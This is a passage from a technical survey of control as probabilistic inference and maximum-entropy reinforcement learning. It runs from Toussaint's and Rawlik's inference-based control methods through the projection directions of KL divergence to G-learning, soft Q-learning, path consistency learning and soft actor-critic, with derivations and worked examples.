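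Repeating the inference, with each round's answer as the next round's prior, fixes this. After the first round the useless action has probability zero, and over successive rounds the probability of R rises from 0.474 to 0.618 and then 0.745. This is again expectation-maximisation, applied to the probability of reaching the goal.

### A mixture over horizons

Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey removed the fixed deadline in 2006 and also allowed rewards at every step. In their model the horizon $T$ is random. The system runs for $T$ steps and then produces a single yes/no observation, which is "yes" with probability equal to the reward at that moment. If the horizon has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$ for $T = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, then

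$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_T, a_T)] = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T r(s_T, a_T)\Big].$$

Maximising this likelihood is exactly the ordinary discounted problem, with no temperature and no penalty for leaving a reference policy.

The horizons are alternatives, so their probabilities add, just as rewards do. But every step has its own optimality variable, and all of them must be "yes", so their probabilities multiply and the likelihood becomes the average of $e^{-C/\lambda}$. Suppose one machine earns 0.5 at each of ten steps, and a second earns either 1 or 0 at every step, with equal chances of all 1s and all 0s. The two are equally good under the mixture. With a cost of $1-r$ per step and $\lambda = 1$, the first has a likelihood of $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ and the second 0.5.

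The expectation-maximisation update also has a simple form here. Let $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ be the ordinary discounted rewards of the current policy, with no soft minimum or maximum. Summing over all horizons gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q^\pi(s,a)}{V^\pi(s)},$$

which is Dayan and Hinton's rule with long-run rewards in place of immediate ones. If one instead puts all the probability on the action with the highest $Q^\pi$, the two steps become policy iteration, which Howard had published in 1960. With exact inference, then, the graphical model leads back to a known algorithm. Any practical gain has to come from approximate inference in problems too large to solve exactly.

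### Optimality variables and Gaussian messages

Robots have continuous states, and their designers usually write costs as squared errors. Toussaint proposed approximate inference control for such problems in 2009. He gave each step a yes/no task variable, which Levine's tutorial later called an optimality variable, and set them all to "yes". The exponential of a negative squared error is a Gaussian, so for a linear system every message is also Gaussian, and computing it takes only matrix algebra.

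The distribution over the robot's state at each step is a product of three Gaussians. The forward message describes where the robot is likely to be, given its start and the earlier costs. The backward message describes which states have low future costs, and the third Gaussian comes from the current step's cost. Suppose the forward message has mean 0 and variance 4, the backward message has mean 3 and variance 1, and the cost is $\tfrac12(x-2)^2$ at temperature 1, which gives a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. Multiplying Gaussians adds their inverse variances, here 0.25, 1 and 1, so the product has mean $5/2.25 = 2.22$ and variance 0.44. A real robot's dynamics aren't linear, so the method uses a linear approximation near the current estimate of the path, recomputes the messages, and repeats until the path stops changing.

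Watson and Peters, in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, compare Toussaint's method with Gauss-Newton trajectory optimisers, which also solve a sequence of linear-quadratic problems. The computations were similar, but Toussaint's method converged faster, which they attribute to its exploratory forward pass and its prior over the controls. They also identify two weaknesses in the method. The prior represents both the control cost and the amount of exploration, so changing one changes the other. The designer also has to manually set the scale that turns costs into probabilities.

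Input inference for control, a successor, fits that scale by expectation-maximisation and lets the exploration vary. Watson and Peters tested it on swinging up a pole attached to a cart, with noisy dynamics. In 100 runs, the middle 80 percent of costs lay between 85,000 and 87,000, compared with 121,000 to 122,000 for guided policy search and 142,000 to 146,000 for the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, a standard Gauss-Newton method. Their version included a controller that falls back on the planned actions when the state strays far from the expected path. A variant that ignored the noise while planning did slightly better, at 82,000 to 84,000. They report that the noisy setting needed more careful tuning because the approximate inference is less accurate when uncertainty is large.

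### KL control

Todorov's problems, in which the agent chooses the next state's probabilities subject to a KL penalty, can be written as inference without optimality variables. Kappen, Vicenç Gómez and Manfred Opper showed this in a paper released in 2009 and published in 2012. If $\nu_0$ and $\nu$ are the passive and chosen distributions over whole state sequences and $\ell$ is the state cost of a sequence, the expected total cost at temperature 1 is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu \,\|\, \nu_0 e^{-\ell})$, with $\nu_0 e^{-\ell}$ left unnormalised. The minimiser is again the target distribution, so the optimal control is a conditional probability in a graphical model.

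The advantage appears when the state has many parts. Ten agents on a board of 100 squares have $100^{10}$ joint positions, far too many for Todorov's linear solver. Approximate inference algorithms avoid listing the joint positions by passing messages between a few variables at a time. Kappen, Gómez and Opper applied such algorithms to instances of a block-stacking task and a cooperative game with several agents that were too complex for exact computation.

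Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, objected that this solution gives the best distribution over states but not the actions, and often no policy produces that distribution. In discrete time this happens even in a one-step linear problem. Suppose a cart starts at distance $x$ from its target, a push and noise of variance 1 move it, and the terminal cost is half the squared remaining distance. The optimal state distribution has mean $x/2$ and variance $1/2$, but a push can only shift the mean, so the variance stays at 1. Kappen's continuous-time problems do not have this difficulty, because conditioning changes the drift but not the noise.

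### Each solution as the next reference

Toussaint's trajectory method had worked on robots without a clear account of how its answers relate to minimising expected cost. Rawlik and colleagues supplied one for any cost and any dynamics. Let $\tilde p_{\pi_0}(\tau) = p_{\pi_0}(\tau)\, e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}$ be the target distribution before normalisation, with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy. Then the fixed-dynamics objective, divided by $\lambda$, is a KL divergence:

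$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi \,\|\, \tilde p_{\pi_0}\big) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{C(\tau)}{\lambda} + \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big].$$

If policies must be deterministic and actions are discrete, $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is zero for every action taken. If $\pi_0$ is also uniform, the remaining logarithms add up to a constant, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising expected cost. This duality is exact at every temperature, but the restricted problem is as hard as the original one.

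Lifting the restriction makes the problem easy and changes its answer to the fixed-dynamics solution, which is soft. Rawlik and colleagues recover the ordinary optimum by repeating the calculation with each solution as the next reference:

$$\pi_{n+1} = \arg\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi \,\|\, \tilde p_{\pi_n}\big).$$

The expected cost falls in every round until the policy stops changing. Keeping $\pi_n$ would give a divergence of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[C]/\lambda$. The new policy's divergence is no larger, and it equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{n+1}}[C]/\lambda$ plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\pi_{n+1}} \| p_{\pi_n})$, where the KL term is positive if the policy has changed.

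A falling cost could still level off above the optimum. To rule this out, compare the iterates with any fixed policy $\hat\pi$, such as the optimal one. The soft policy satisfies $\log(\pi_{n+1}/\pi_n) = -(Q_t - V_t)/\lambda$. Summed along a trajectory and averaged under $\hat\pi$, all the soft values except the first cancel, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\hat\pi} \| p_{\pi_{n+1}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\hat\pi} \| p_{\pi_n}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[C] - V_1(s_1)}{\lambda} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[C] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{n+1}}[C]}{\lambda}.$$

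The inequality holds because the soft value includes a KL penalty on top of the expected cost. So while $\pi_{n+1}$ is worse than $\hat\pi$, each round moves the policy closer to $\hat\pi$ by an amount that grows with the gap in cost. Adding up $N$ rounds, and using the fact that the costs never rise, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[C] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[C] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\hat\pi} \| p_{\pi_0}).$$

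The starting policy must give every action some probability, or the divergence on the right side of the bound could be infinite. For the cart that starts on the left with two reliable moves available, the divergence is $2\log 2 = 1.386$ if the starting policy gives all actions equal probability. At $\lambda = 1$, the bound guarantees a cost within 0.014 of the minimum after 100 rounds, and the policy's actual cost is within 0.006 of the minimum after three.

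The temperature stays fixed, so it affects the speed of convergence but not the solution. This iteration reaches the global optimum, whereas Toussaint and Storkey's kind of expectation-maximisation guarantees only a local one. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010), an earlier version of the work, conjectured convergence to the optimal policy, which was proved later.

### Psi-learning

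With no fixed end the minimisation has no closed form, so Rawlik and colleagues update only the first decision in each round, as value iteration does. They store a number $\Psi(s,a)$ for each state and action. With $\bar\Psi(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\Psi(s,a)}$, the policy is $e^{\Psi(s,a) - \bar\Psi(s)}$. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can learn $\Psi$ from single moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\Psi(s,a) \leftarrow \Psi(s,a) + \eta\Big[-\frac{c(s,a)}{\lambda} + \gamma\, \bar\Psi(s') - \bar\Psi(s)\Big],$$

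where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Q-learning has the estimate for the action itself as the last term in the bracket, where this rule has $\bar\Psi(s)$, a soft maximum over all actions. As learning proceeds, $\bar\Psi$ approaches the ordinary optimal cost-to-go times $-1/\lambda$, and $\Psi$ falls without limit for every action that isn't optimal. In the cart example, take the middle position with one step to go and $\lambda = 1$. Once $\bar\Psi$ has reached $-2$ there, the bracket is 0 for moving and $-1 - 4 + 2 = -3$ for staying, so each further attempt at staying makes it less likely.

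Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Gómez and Kappen had independently arrived at the same update and called it dynamic policy programming. Rawlik and colleagues acknowledge this and present their own derivation as more general because it also covers finite horizons and continuous actions.

The first test of Psi-learning used a grid with obstacles, where moves succeeded with probability 0.8 and every step away from the target cost 1. Psi-learning and Q-learning learned from random behaviour and ended with the same error in the cost-to-go, but Psi-learning consistently needed fewer samples. It needed fewer still when it explored with its own current policy. Todorov's Z-learning had shown a similar advantage over Q-learning, but only on problems in his linear class, a restriction that Psi-learning does not have.

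A second test was balancing a pole on a cart, with continuous states and forces. Starting from a policy with zero mean and large variance, Psi-learning found a stabilising policy within 400 episodes. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, didn't reliably learn from such a start. Rawlik and colleagues therefore started the best of these methods, the episodic natural actor-critic, from the policies that Psi-learning had reached after 400 episodes. Psi-learning still improved faster from that point and reached a lower cost. The result depends somewhat on the set-up, since they had replaced the benchmark's stepwise cost with a smoother one that is more informative when the policy is untrained.

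Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar returned to Kappen's linear class in *Path Integral Control by Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Embedding* (2013). Kappen's sampling estimator needs new paths whenever the starting point changes. Their method instead uses recorded transitions to estimate the operation that computes each step's backward message from the next step's. The same data can then be reused for new tasks with the same dynamics. On a version of Kappen's slit problem, the method's policies clearly outperformed those from path sampling with the same number of trajectories.

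### Two directions of projection

An inference algorithm run on a model with optimality variables performs exact conditioning, returning action probabilities given that those variables are "yes". Rawlik and colleagues also studied repeating this step, using each round's conditioned policy as the next round's reference. They call this posterior policy iteration and state that it converges to the policy that minimises the risk-seeking entropic risk of the total cost. Toussaint's trajectory method amounts to one round of it.

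They measured the effect on the pole swing-up task. At a temperature of $\lambda = 1$, Toussaint's setting, the cost differed substantially from that of a standard risk-neutral method, and lower temperatures made costs much more variable. As the temperature rose, performance quickly approached the standard method's. A designer can therefore use ordinary inference software for control if the temperature is high enough to keep the bias toward luck small.

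Gerhard Neumann had explained in 2011 why matching the same target can lead to different policies. KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to project the target distribution $p^*$ onto the distributions that a policy can produce. Bhole and colleagues credit Neumann with first distinguishing them. The information projection minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \| p^*)$ and gives the fixed-dynamics solution. The moment projection minimises

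$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \| p_\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \text{a term that does not depend on } \pi,$$

and the best policy copies the action frequencies of the target, $\pi_t(a \mid s) = p^*(a \mid s)$. This is exact conditioning, and also the maximisation step derived above.

The projections differ because they average over different distributions. In the safe-or-risky example, the risky action and its bad outcome occur together with probability 0.0003 under the target, but 60 percent of the time if the controller copies the target's action probabilities. The moment projection gives this combination little weight because it averages over the target, while the information projection gives it heavy weight because it averages over what the policy actually causes.

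| Projection | One round gives | Repeated rounds approach | How to compute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\Vert\, p^*)$ | Fixed-dynamics solution | Ordinary optimal policy | Backward recursion |
| Moment, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\Vert\, p_\pi)$ | Exact conditioning | Risk-seeking optimal policy | Backward recursion or standard inference |

The last column comes from *Deterministic Trajectory Optimization through Probabilistic Optimal Control* (Mahmoudi Filabadi, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur, 2024). It limits the original plan of solving control problems with inference software, because standard inference computes the risk-seeking solution and the risk-neutral solution needs a separate recursion.

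Rawlik and colleagues stated the limit of the moment projection in 2012 and referred to a proof in their supplement, but later accounts disagree about who established it. Bhole and colleagues attribute it to Tom Lefebvre's *Probabilistic Control and Majorization of Optimal Control* (2022; journal version 2024), and Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues write that earlier work had only assumed it. Lefebvre's clearer contribution was to identify the moment projection with exact conditioning and to show that it keeps the linear recursion and the path-sampling formula.

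Both projections belong to the Rényi family of Ito and Kashima. The information projection has order 1, and the moment projection is the limit as the order goes to zero, with the divergence divided by its order. Expectation-maximisation on optimality variables can't produce the family's risk-averse policies. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, each policy in the family has the same average action as Jacobson's 1973 controller with the same risk sensitivity.

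### Iterating without random dynamics

Under deterministic dynamics the two projections coincide, because a policy can produce the target exactly. Each round multiplies the trajectory probabilities by $e^{-C/\lambda}$ again, so after $n$ rounds

$$p_{\pi_n}(\tau) \propto p_{\pi_0}(\tau)\, e^{-nC(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

Running $n$ rounds at temperature $\lambda$ is the same as solving the problem once at temperature $\lambda/n$. Standard inference then leads to the ordinary optimum, without favoring actions that rely on lucky outcomes.

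Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues use this to plan paths for machines with negligible random disturbances. They also update the temperature in the maximisation step, setting it to the expected total cost divided by the number of cost terms. If 20 terms add up to 40 on average, the next temperature is 2, and it falls as the plans improve. With random dynamics, changing the temperature would change the problem, because each temperature has its own risk-seeking optimum.

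They compared two versions of their method with an earlier optimiser on a pendulum swing-up task. The earlier optimiser evaluates the dynamics at test points around the current path, and the spread of these points must be set by hand. Their method takes the spread from the policy's remaining uncertainty. With the smallest set of test points, only the version based on standard inference found the best path. With larger sets, all the methods found it in a similar number of iterations, though the new ones reduced the cost more in the first iteration.

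*Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) shows that the update in MPPI, the sampling planner, is also a round of expectation-maximisation when its averages are exact. The expectation step computes the planner's weights, and the maximisation step fits a Gaussian of fixed covariance to the weighted plans. With exact averages, the guarantee that Dayan and Hinton used in 1997 therefore applies, and MPPI's free energy never rises from one round to the next. The expectation-maximisation argument holds for any sampling variance, whereas Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang's gradient analysis needed a large one to reach the same conclusion.

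## Soft Q-learning and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2018

Rawlik and colleagues had tried Psi-learning only on small problems. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers developed other soft learning rules and combined them with neural networks, which can estimate values in states the agent has never visited. This let them train agents on video games and simulated robots with many joints. Reinforcement learning maximises rewards, so from here on $r(s,a) = -c(s,a)$, and $V$ and $Q$ are rewards-to-go, which have the opposite sign to the costs-to-go used so far.

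### The discounted soft Bellman equations

For a task with no fixed end and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the fixed-dynamics recursion becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}.$$

With rewards in place of costs, the soft minimum becomes a soft maximum. Rust solved the same equations in 1987, using costs and weighting every action equally. Levine derives them by holding the transition probabilities fixed.

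When there is no last step, a backward pass has no starting point. Instead, one can start from any guess for $Q$ and apply the equations repeatedly. This works because each application, called a backup, is a contraction, which means it brings any two guesses closer together.

To prove this, suppose that two guesses $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $\delta$ for every state and action. Then $Q_1 \le Q_2 + \delta$, and so

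$$V_1(s) \le \lambda \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q_2(s,a) + \delta)/\lambda} = V_2(s) + \delta.$$

Swapping the two guesses gives the opposite inequality, so the soft values also differ by at most $\delta$. Averaging over next states can't increase the largest difference, and the discount then multiplies it by $\gamma$. The guesses therefore differ by at most $\gamma\delta$ after one backup.

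A standard theorem about contractions guarantees that repeated backups converge to a fixed point, which further backups leave unchanged. The fixed point is unique because a backup would have to bring any two fixed points closer together while leaving both unchanged. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 backups make it at least a thousand times smaller. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, also prove that the fixed point is the highest value any policy can achieve on the penalised objective.

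### Averaging under the softmax can fail

A similar-looking backup replaces $V(s)$ with the average of $Q$ under its own softmax policy, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$. This average equals the soft value plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reference, so the backup omits the penalty for departing from the reference. It need not be a contraction, because raising the higher of two Q-values increases the average directly and also shifts probability toward that action. If the reference weights two actions equally and their Q-values differ by $2.4\lambda$, raising the higher one by a small amount raises the average by about 1.1 times as much, which is still more than the original increase after multiplying by a discount factor of 0.98.

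Suppose an agent can stop, which earns nothing and ends the task, or continue, which earns 0.2 and returns it to the same choice. Let $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\lambda = 1$, with a uniform reference. The averaging backup has fixed points at 0.52, 2.99 and 9.98 for the value of continuing. Repeated backups converge to 0.52 when started from 0 and to 9.98 when started from 5. At 0.52, the agent puts a low value on continuing because it expects to stop soon, and the low value makes it stop soon. The soft backup has a single fixed point, at 0.44, because its policy always maximizes the objective that the backup evaluates.

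Michael Littman had shown in 1996 that the averaging backup isn't a contraction. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published the first example they knew of where this backup has two fixed points. The example has two states, a discount factor of 0.98 and a temperature of about 0.06. When they ran SARSA, which updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next, the estimates kept jumping between the two fixed points.

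Asadi and Littman instead proposed the log-average-exp, which they called mellowmax. It is the soft maximum with a uniform reference distribution. The usual softmax policy has an average Q-value above the mellowmax value, because the soft value subtracts a penalty. Asadi and Littman wanted the two to be equal, so they chose a separate, higher temperature for the policy in each state.

A backup without a convergence guarantee can still work well. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, got higher test scores when its learning targets used the softmax average instead of the maximum. The improvement didn't depend on how the agent explored.

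### G-learning and the winner's curse

Q-learning takes a maximum over value estimates that are noisy early in training, so it tends to select actions whose estimates are too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the larger estimate averages 0.56. Later updates spread the error to other states, and the agent must spend time unlearning it.

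Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, reduce this bias by using a soft maximum with a reference policy. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, their G-learning rule, written for rewards, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[r + \gamma\lambda \log \sum_{a'} \pi_0(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda} - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With two worthless actions, a uniform reference and $\lambda = 1$, the soft maximum averages 0.21 instead of 0.56. But it is too low when the actions really differ. If their true values are 0 and $-3$, then even without noise the soft maximum is $-0.64$, while the best action is worth 0.

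The temperature should therefore start high and fall as the estimates improve. Fox and colleagues show that each update has a temperature at which it is unbiased, because the update changes continuously from too low to too high as the temperature falls. Finding this temperature would require already knowing the values being estimated, so in practice they increase $1/\lambda$ in proportion to the number of updates and choose the rate from five trial runs. Their convergence proof covers only a fixed temperature.

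They tested the rule on an 8-by-8 grid with walls, where each move could end in a random slide to a neighbouring square. In one version, every step cost 1. The other two had noisy costs, with standard deviations of 2 and 4. Averaged over 100 runs on both noisy grids, G-learning had less bias, smaller errors and better policies than Q-learning, Psi-learning and two other methods. The chosen schedule lowered the temperature more slowly on noisier grids. After 250,000 updates, the temperature was 0.004 with fixed costs and 0.08 on the noisiest grid.

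Fox and colleagues also tested a rule that always averages over the uniform reference policy. This rule converges to the wrong values, but it beat Q-learning early in every grid test. G-learning starts close to this rule and ends close to Q-learning.

Psi-learning also becomes less random as it learns, because the values it stores for inferior actions fall without limit. If early noise makes a good action look bad, the agent has to undo that penalty later. G-learning keeps every estimate near a meaningful value and controls randomness separately, through the temperature.

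Another test was a walk along the edge of a cliff. A step cost 1 and a fall cost 5, and the agent took a random action one time in ten. Q-learning learned the shortest route, along the edge, and often fell. Early in training, G-learning took routes farther from the edge, because a policy at the edge must rule out downward moves, which takes it far from the uniform reference policy. Its costs during learning were therefore lower.

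### Soft Q-learning with continuous actions

A robot's action may be a set of forces on its joints, each of which can take any value in a range. The sum over actions then becomes an integral,

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \int e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}\, da,$$

with no reference policy, so the objective rewards entropy directly. For a neural network $Q$, this integral has no formula. Drawing an action from the soft policy is also hard, because the distribution may have many peaks. Earlier methods had usually assumed a Gaussian policy.

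Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, estimate the integral by importance sampling. They draw actions from some distribution $q$ and use

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\!\left[\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{q(a)}\right].$$

A uniform $q$ works poorly when there are many joints. If $q$ is the soft policy itself, the ratio is the same for every action, and a single sample gives the exact value. Otherwise the ratio varies, and the logarithm of the sample average is biased low.

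To draw the samples, they train a second network that turns random noise into actions. The training method, Stein variational gradient descent, moves each sampled action along the gradient of $Q$ toward better actions, while also pushing the samples apart in proportion to the temperature. This spreads the samples over all the peaks. Without the repulsion, every sample would climb to a peak, as in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method that trains a network to output a single action with a high Q-value.

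The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of it. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V$ comes from an older copy of the Q-network to keep the targets steady.

The first experiment tested whether the sampler could represent a distribution with several peaks. A point on a plane started in the middle of four symmetrically placed goals. The soft policy reached all four over repeated attempts, while DDPG settled on one.

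Two further tasks favored agents that kept exploring several options. In the first, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming in either direction, with a large bonus past a finish line on one side. Soft Q-learning found the bonus in every run, and DDPG found it in 80 percent of runs. In the second, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze with two passages that looked alike at first, one of which was blocked. It learned the right route in every soft Q-learning run and in 60 percent of the DDPG runs.

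The last experiment tested pretraining. Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded the four-legged robot for its speed in any direction, and it learned to run in a random direction each time. They then trained it further in a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped one. It learned these tasks faster than a robot trained from scratch with DDPG. Pretraining with DDPG gave a poor start because the robot had learned to run in one arbitrary direction, usually the wrong one for the new task.

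These tasks suit a method that learns several solutions, and soft Q-learning was compared only with DDPG. A year later, some of the same researchers wrote that soft Q-learning and related methods generally did no better than the best alternatives when learning from scratch, though they could help with exploration and fine-tuning.

### An equation for every trajectory

Q-learning uses one transition at a time, so a reward can take many updates to affect the value estimates of earlier states. Using several steps at once is risky with old data, because if a recorded trajectory contains a bad action, its rewards are a poor guide to how well an optimal agent would do. The soft equations avoid this problem because each action's probability shows how far the action's value falls below the soft value of the state.

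To derive the result for deterministic dynamics, take the logarithm of the soft policy and substitute $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$:

$$V(s) - \gamma V(s') = r(s,a) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

This holds for every action, including bad ones. Writing it for $d$ successive steps, multiplying the $i$-th equation by $\gamma^{i-1}$ and adding them all up cancels the intermediate values:

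$$V(s_1) - \gamma^d V(s_{d+1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \gamma^{i-1}\Big[r(s_i,a_i) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\Big].$$

In the two-step tree from the section on deterministic dynamics, three trajectories earn a total reward of $-1$ and one earns $-4$. The trajectory that earns $-4$ has probability 0.016 under the soft policy and 0.25 under the reference, so the right side is $-4 + 2.73 = -1.27$. The right side is also $-1.27$ for the other three trajectories, and this is the soft value of the start.

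Conversely, suppose a policy $\pi$ and a function $V$ satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action. Solving it for $\pi(a \mid s)$ and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 gives the soft Bellman equation for $V$. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the optimal soft value and $\pi$ is the optimal soft policy.

Nachum and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, path consistency learning. Two networks represent $V$ and $\pi$, and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the multi-step equation. The trajectories can come from the current policy, a replay buffer or an expert. A similar condition on whole trajectories later appeared in generative modelling as trajectory balance.

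The experiments compared path consistency learning with A3C and an improved DQN on a random decision tree and on symbol-manipulation tasks, such as copying a sequence or adding numbers digit by digit. A3C is an actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of its value (the critic). After each method's settings were tuned, path consistency learning was about as good as A3C on the easy tasks and clearly better on the harder ones. DQN did worse throughout. Adding ten expert trajectories to the replay buffer improved results a lot on the hardest tasks, with no change to the algorithm.

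When the dynamics are random, the equation holds only on average over next states. Suppose a state has one action, which gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, without discounting. The first state's value is 1, but the two sides of the equation differ by $+1$ or $-1$ on each transition. The average squared difference is therefore 1 even though all the values are correct, and training can reduce it by wrongly moving the values of the two next states closer together. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point to others' proposed remedies. Their references include Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and Fox, but not Rust.

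### When Q-learning is a policy gradient

Unlike Q-learning, policy-gradient methods can increase the probability of actions that turned out well without estimating what each action is worth. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) shows that with a KL penalty, the two methods can make the same update.

Consider a single decision with a random reward $r$. A network gives a Q-value $q(a)$ for each action, which determines a soft value $v$ and a soft policy $\pi$. The definition of the policy can be rearranged to

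$$q(a) = v + \lambda \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Soft Q-learning reduces the average of $\tfrac12 (q(a) - r)^2$. If the actions come from $\pi$ itself, substituting for $q$ gives the gradient with respect to the network's parameters:

$$-\lambda\, \nabla\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big) + \Big(v - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big)\nabla v.$$

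The first term is the policy gradient of the penalised objective, multiplied by $-\lambda$. The second moves $v$ toward the penalised reward the policy earns. An actor-critic method makes the same two updates.

The equivalence extends to sequences of decisions if the actions come from the current soft policy, the calculation holds the distribution of visited states fixed, and the rewards include the penalties at future steps. The two gradients are then equal on average, though individual samples can differ. The error in $v$ has a weight of $1/\lambda$ relative to the policy gradient. The usual DQN breaks the first condition because it learns from old data and explores with random actions, so the equivalence applies more directly to versions that learn from fresh experience.

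At the usual temperature of 0.01, the theory implies a weight of 100 on the value error, while actor-critic programs typically use 0.5. In tests on Atari games, a weight of 100 made both methods unstable. Once Schulman and colleagues rescaled the gradients to match the usual weight of 0.5, the learning curves of their Q-learning method closely matched those of A3C.

Schulman and colleagues also tested whether accounting for future entropy affects performance. Many programs add a bonus only for the entropy of the current action. Including future entropy in the returns gave equal or slightly better scores, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for the simpler version.

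Another Atari test compared DQN with two soft versions, using only two runs per game. Rewarding entropy seemed to help slightly, but penalising divergence from a uniform policy made the results worse. The entropy objective differs from the other only by adding a constant reward per step, which favours longer episodes, so the small gain may have had little to do with soft maximisation.

*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument based on convex duality. The argument is rigorous for a single decision but heuristic for sequences of decisions.

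### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning depends on how well its sampler matches the soft policy. If the sampler misses one of the policy's peaks, the agent doesn't try the actions there and misestimates the soft value. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) avoids computing the soft value's integral over actions by evaluating the current policy, even if it differs from the ideal soft policy.

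The algorithm alternates two steps. The evaluation step estimates the soft Q-function of the current policy $\pi$ from

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p,\; a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a') - \lambda \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big].$$

This is a plain average, so one sampled action per next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right side. The projection step then looks within a manageable family $\Pi$, such as Gaussians, for the policy closest to the softmax of $Q^\pi$:

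$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\min_{\pi' \in \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\, \Big\|\, \frac{e^{Q^\pi(s,\cdot)/\lambda}}{Z(s)}\right).$$

The normalising constant $Z(s)$ doesn't affect the minimiser, so nobody has to compute it.

The projection can't make the policy worse. The old policy belongs to $\Pi$ too, so the new one must do at least as well on the quantity that the projection maximises:

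$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}[Q^\pi - \lambda \log \pi_{\text{new}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q^\pi - \lambda \log \pi].$$

The right side is the old policy's soft value, so in every state, using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as using the old one throughout. Repeating the argument for each later step shows that $Q^{\pi_{\text{new}}} \ge Q^\pi$ everywhere. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the alternation converges to the best policy in $\Pi$ when there are finitely many actions and both steps are exact.

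In practice, both steps are approximate. Neural networks represent $Q$ and the policy, and the algorithm alternates small gradient steps on the two, using data from a replay buffer. The proof also requires the new policy to be the best choice in every state at once, but a network that shares parameters between states may be unable to represent such a policy.

Restricting the policy to Gaussians simplifies the method but rules out some policies that soft Q-learning could represent. When an agent is halfway between two goals, the ideal soft policy has two peaks. A single Gaussian must either concentrate on one peak or spread probability over the poor actions in between. Soft actor-critic uses the information projection, which heavily penalises placing probability on poor actions, so its policy usually concentrates on one peak.

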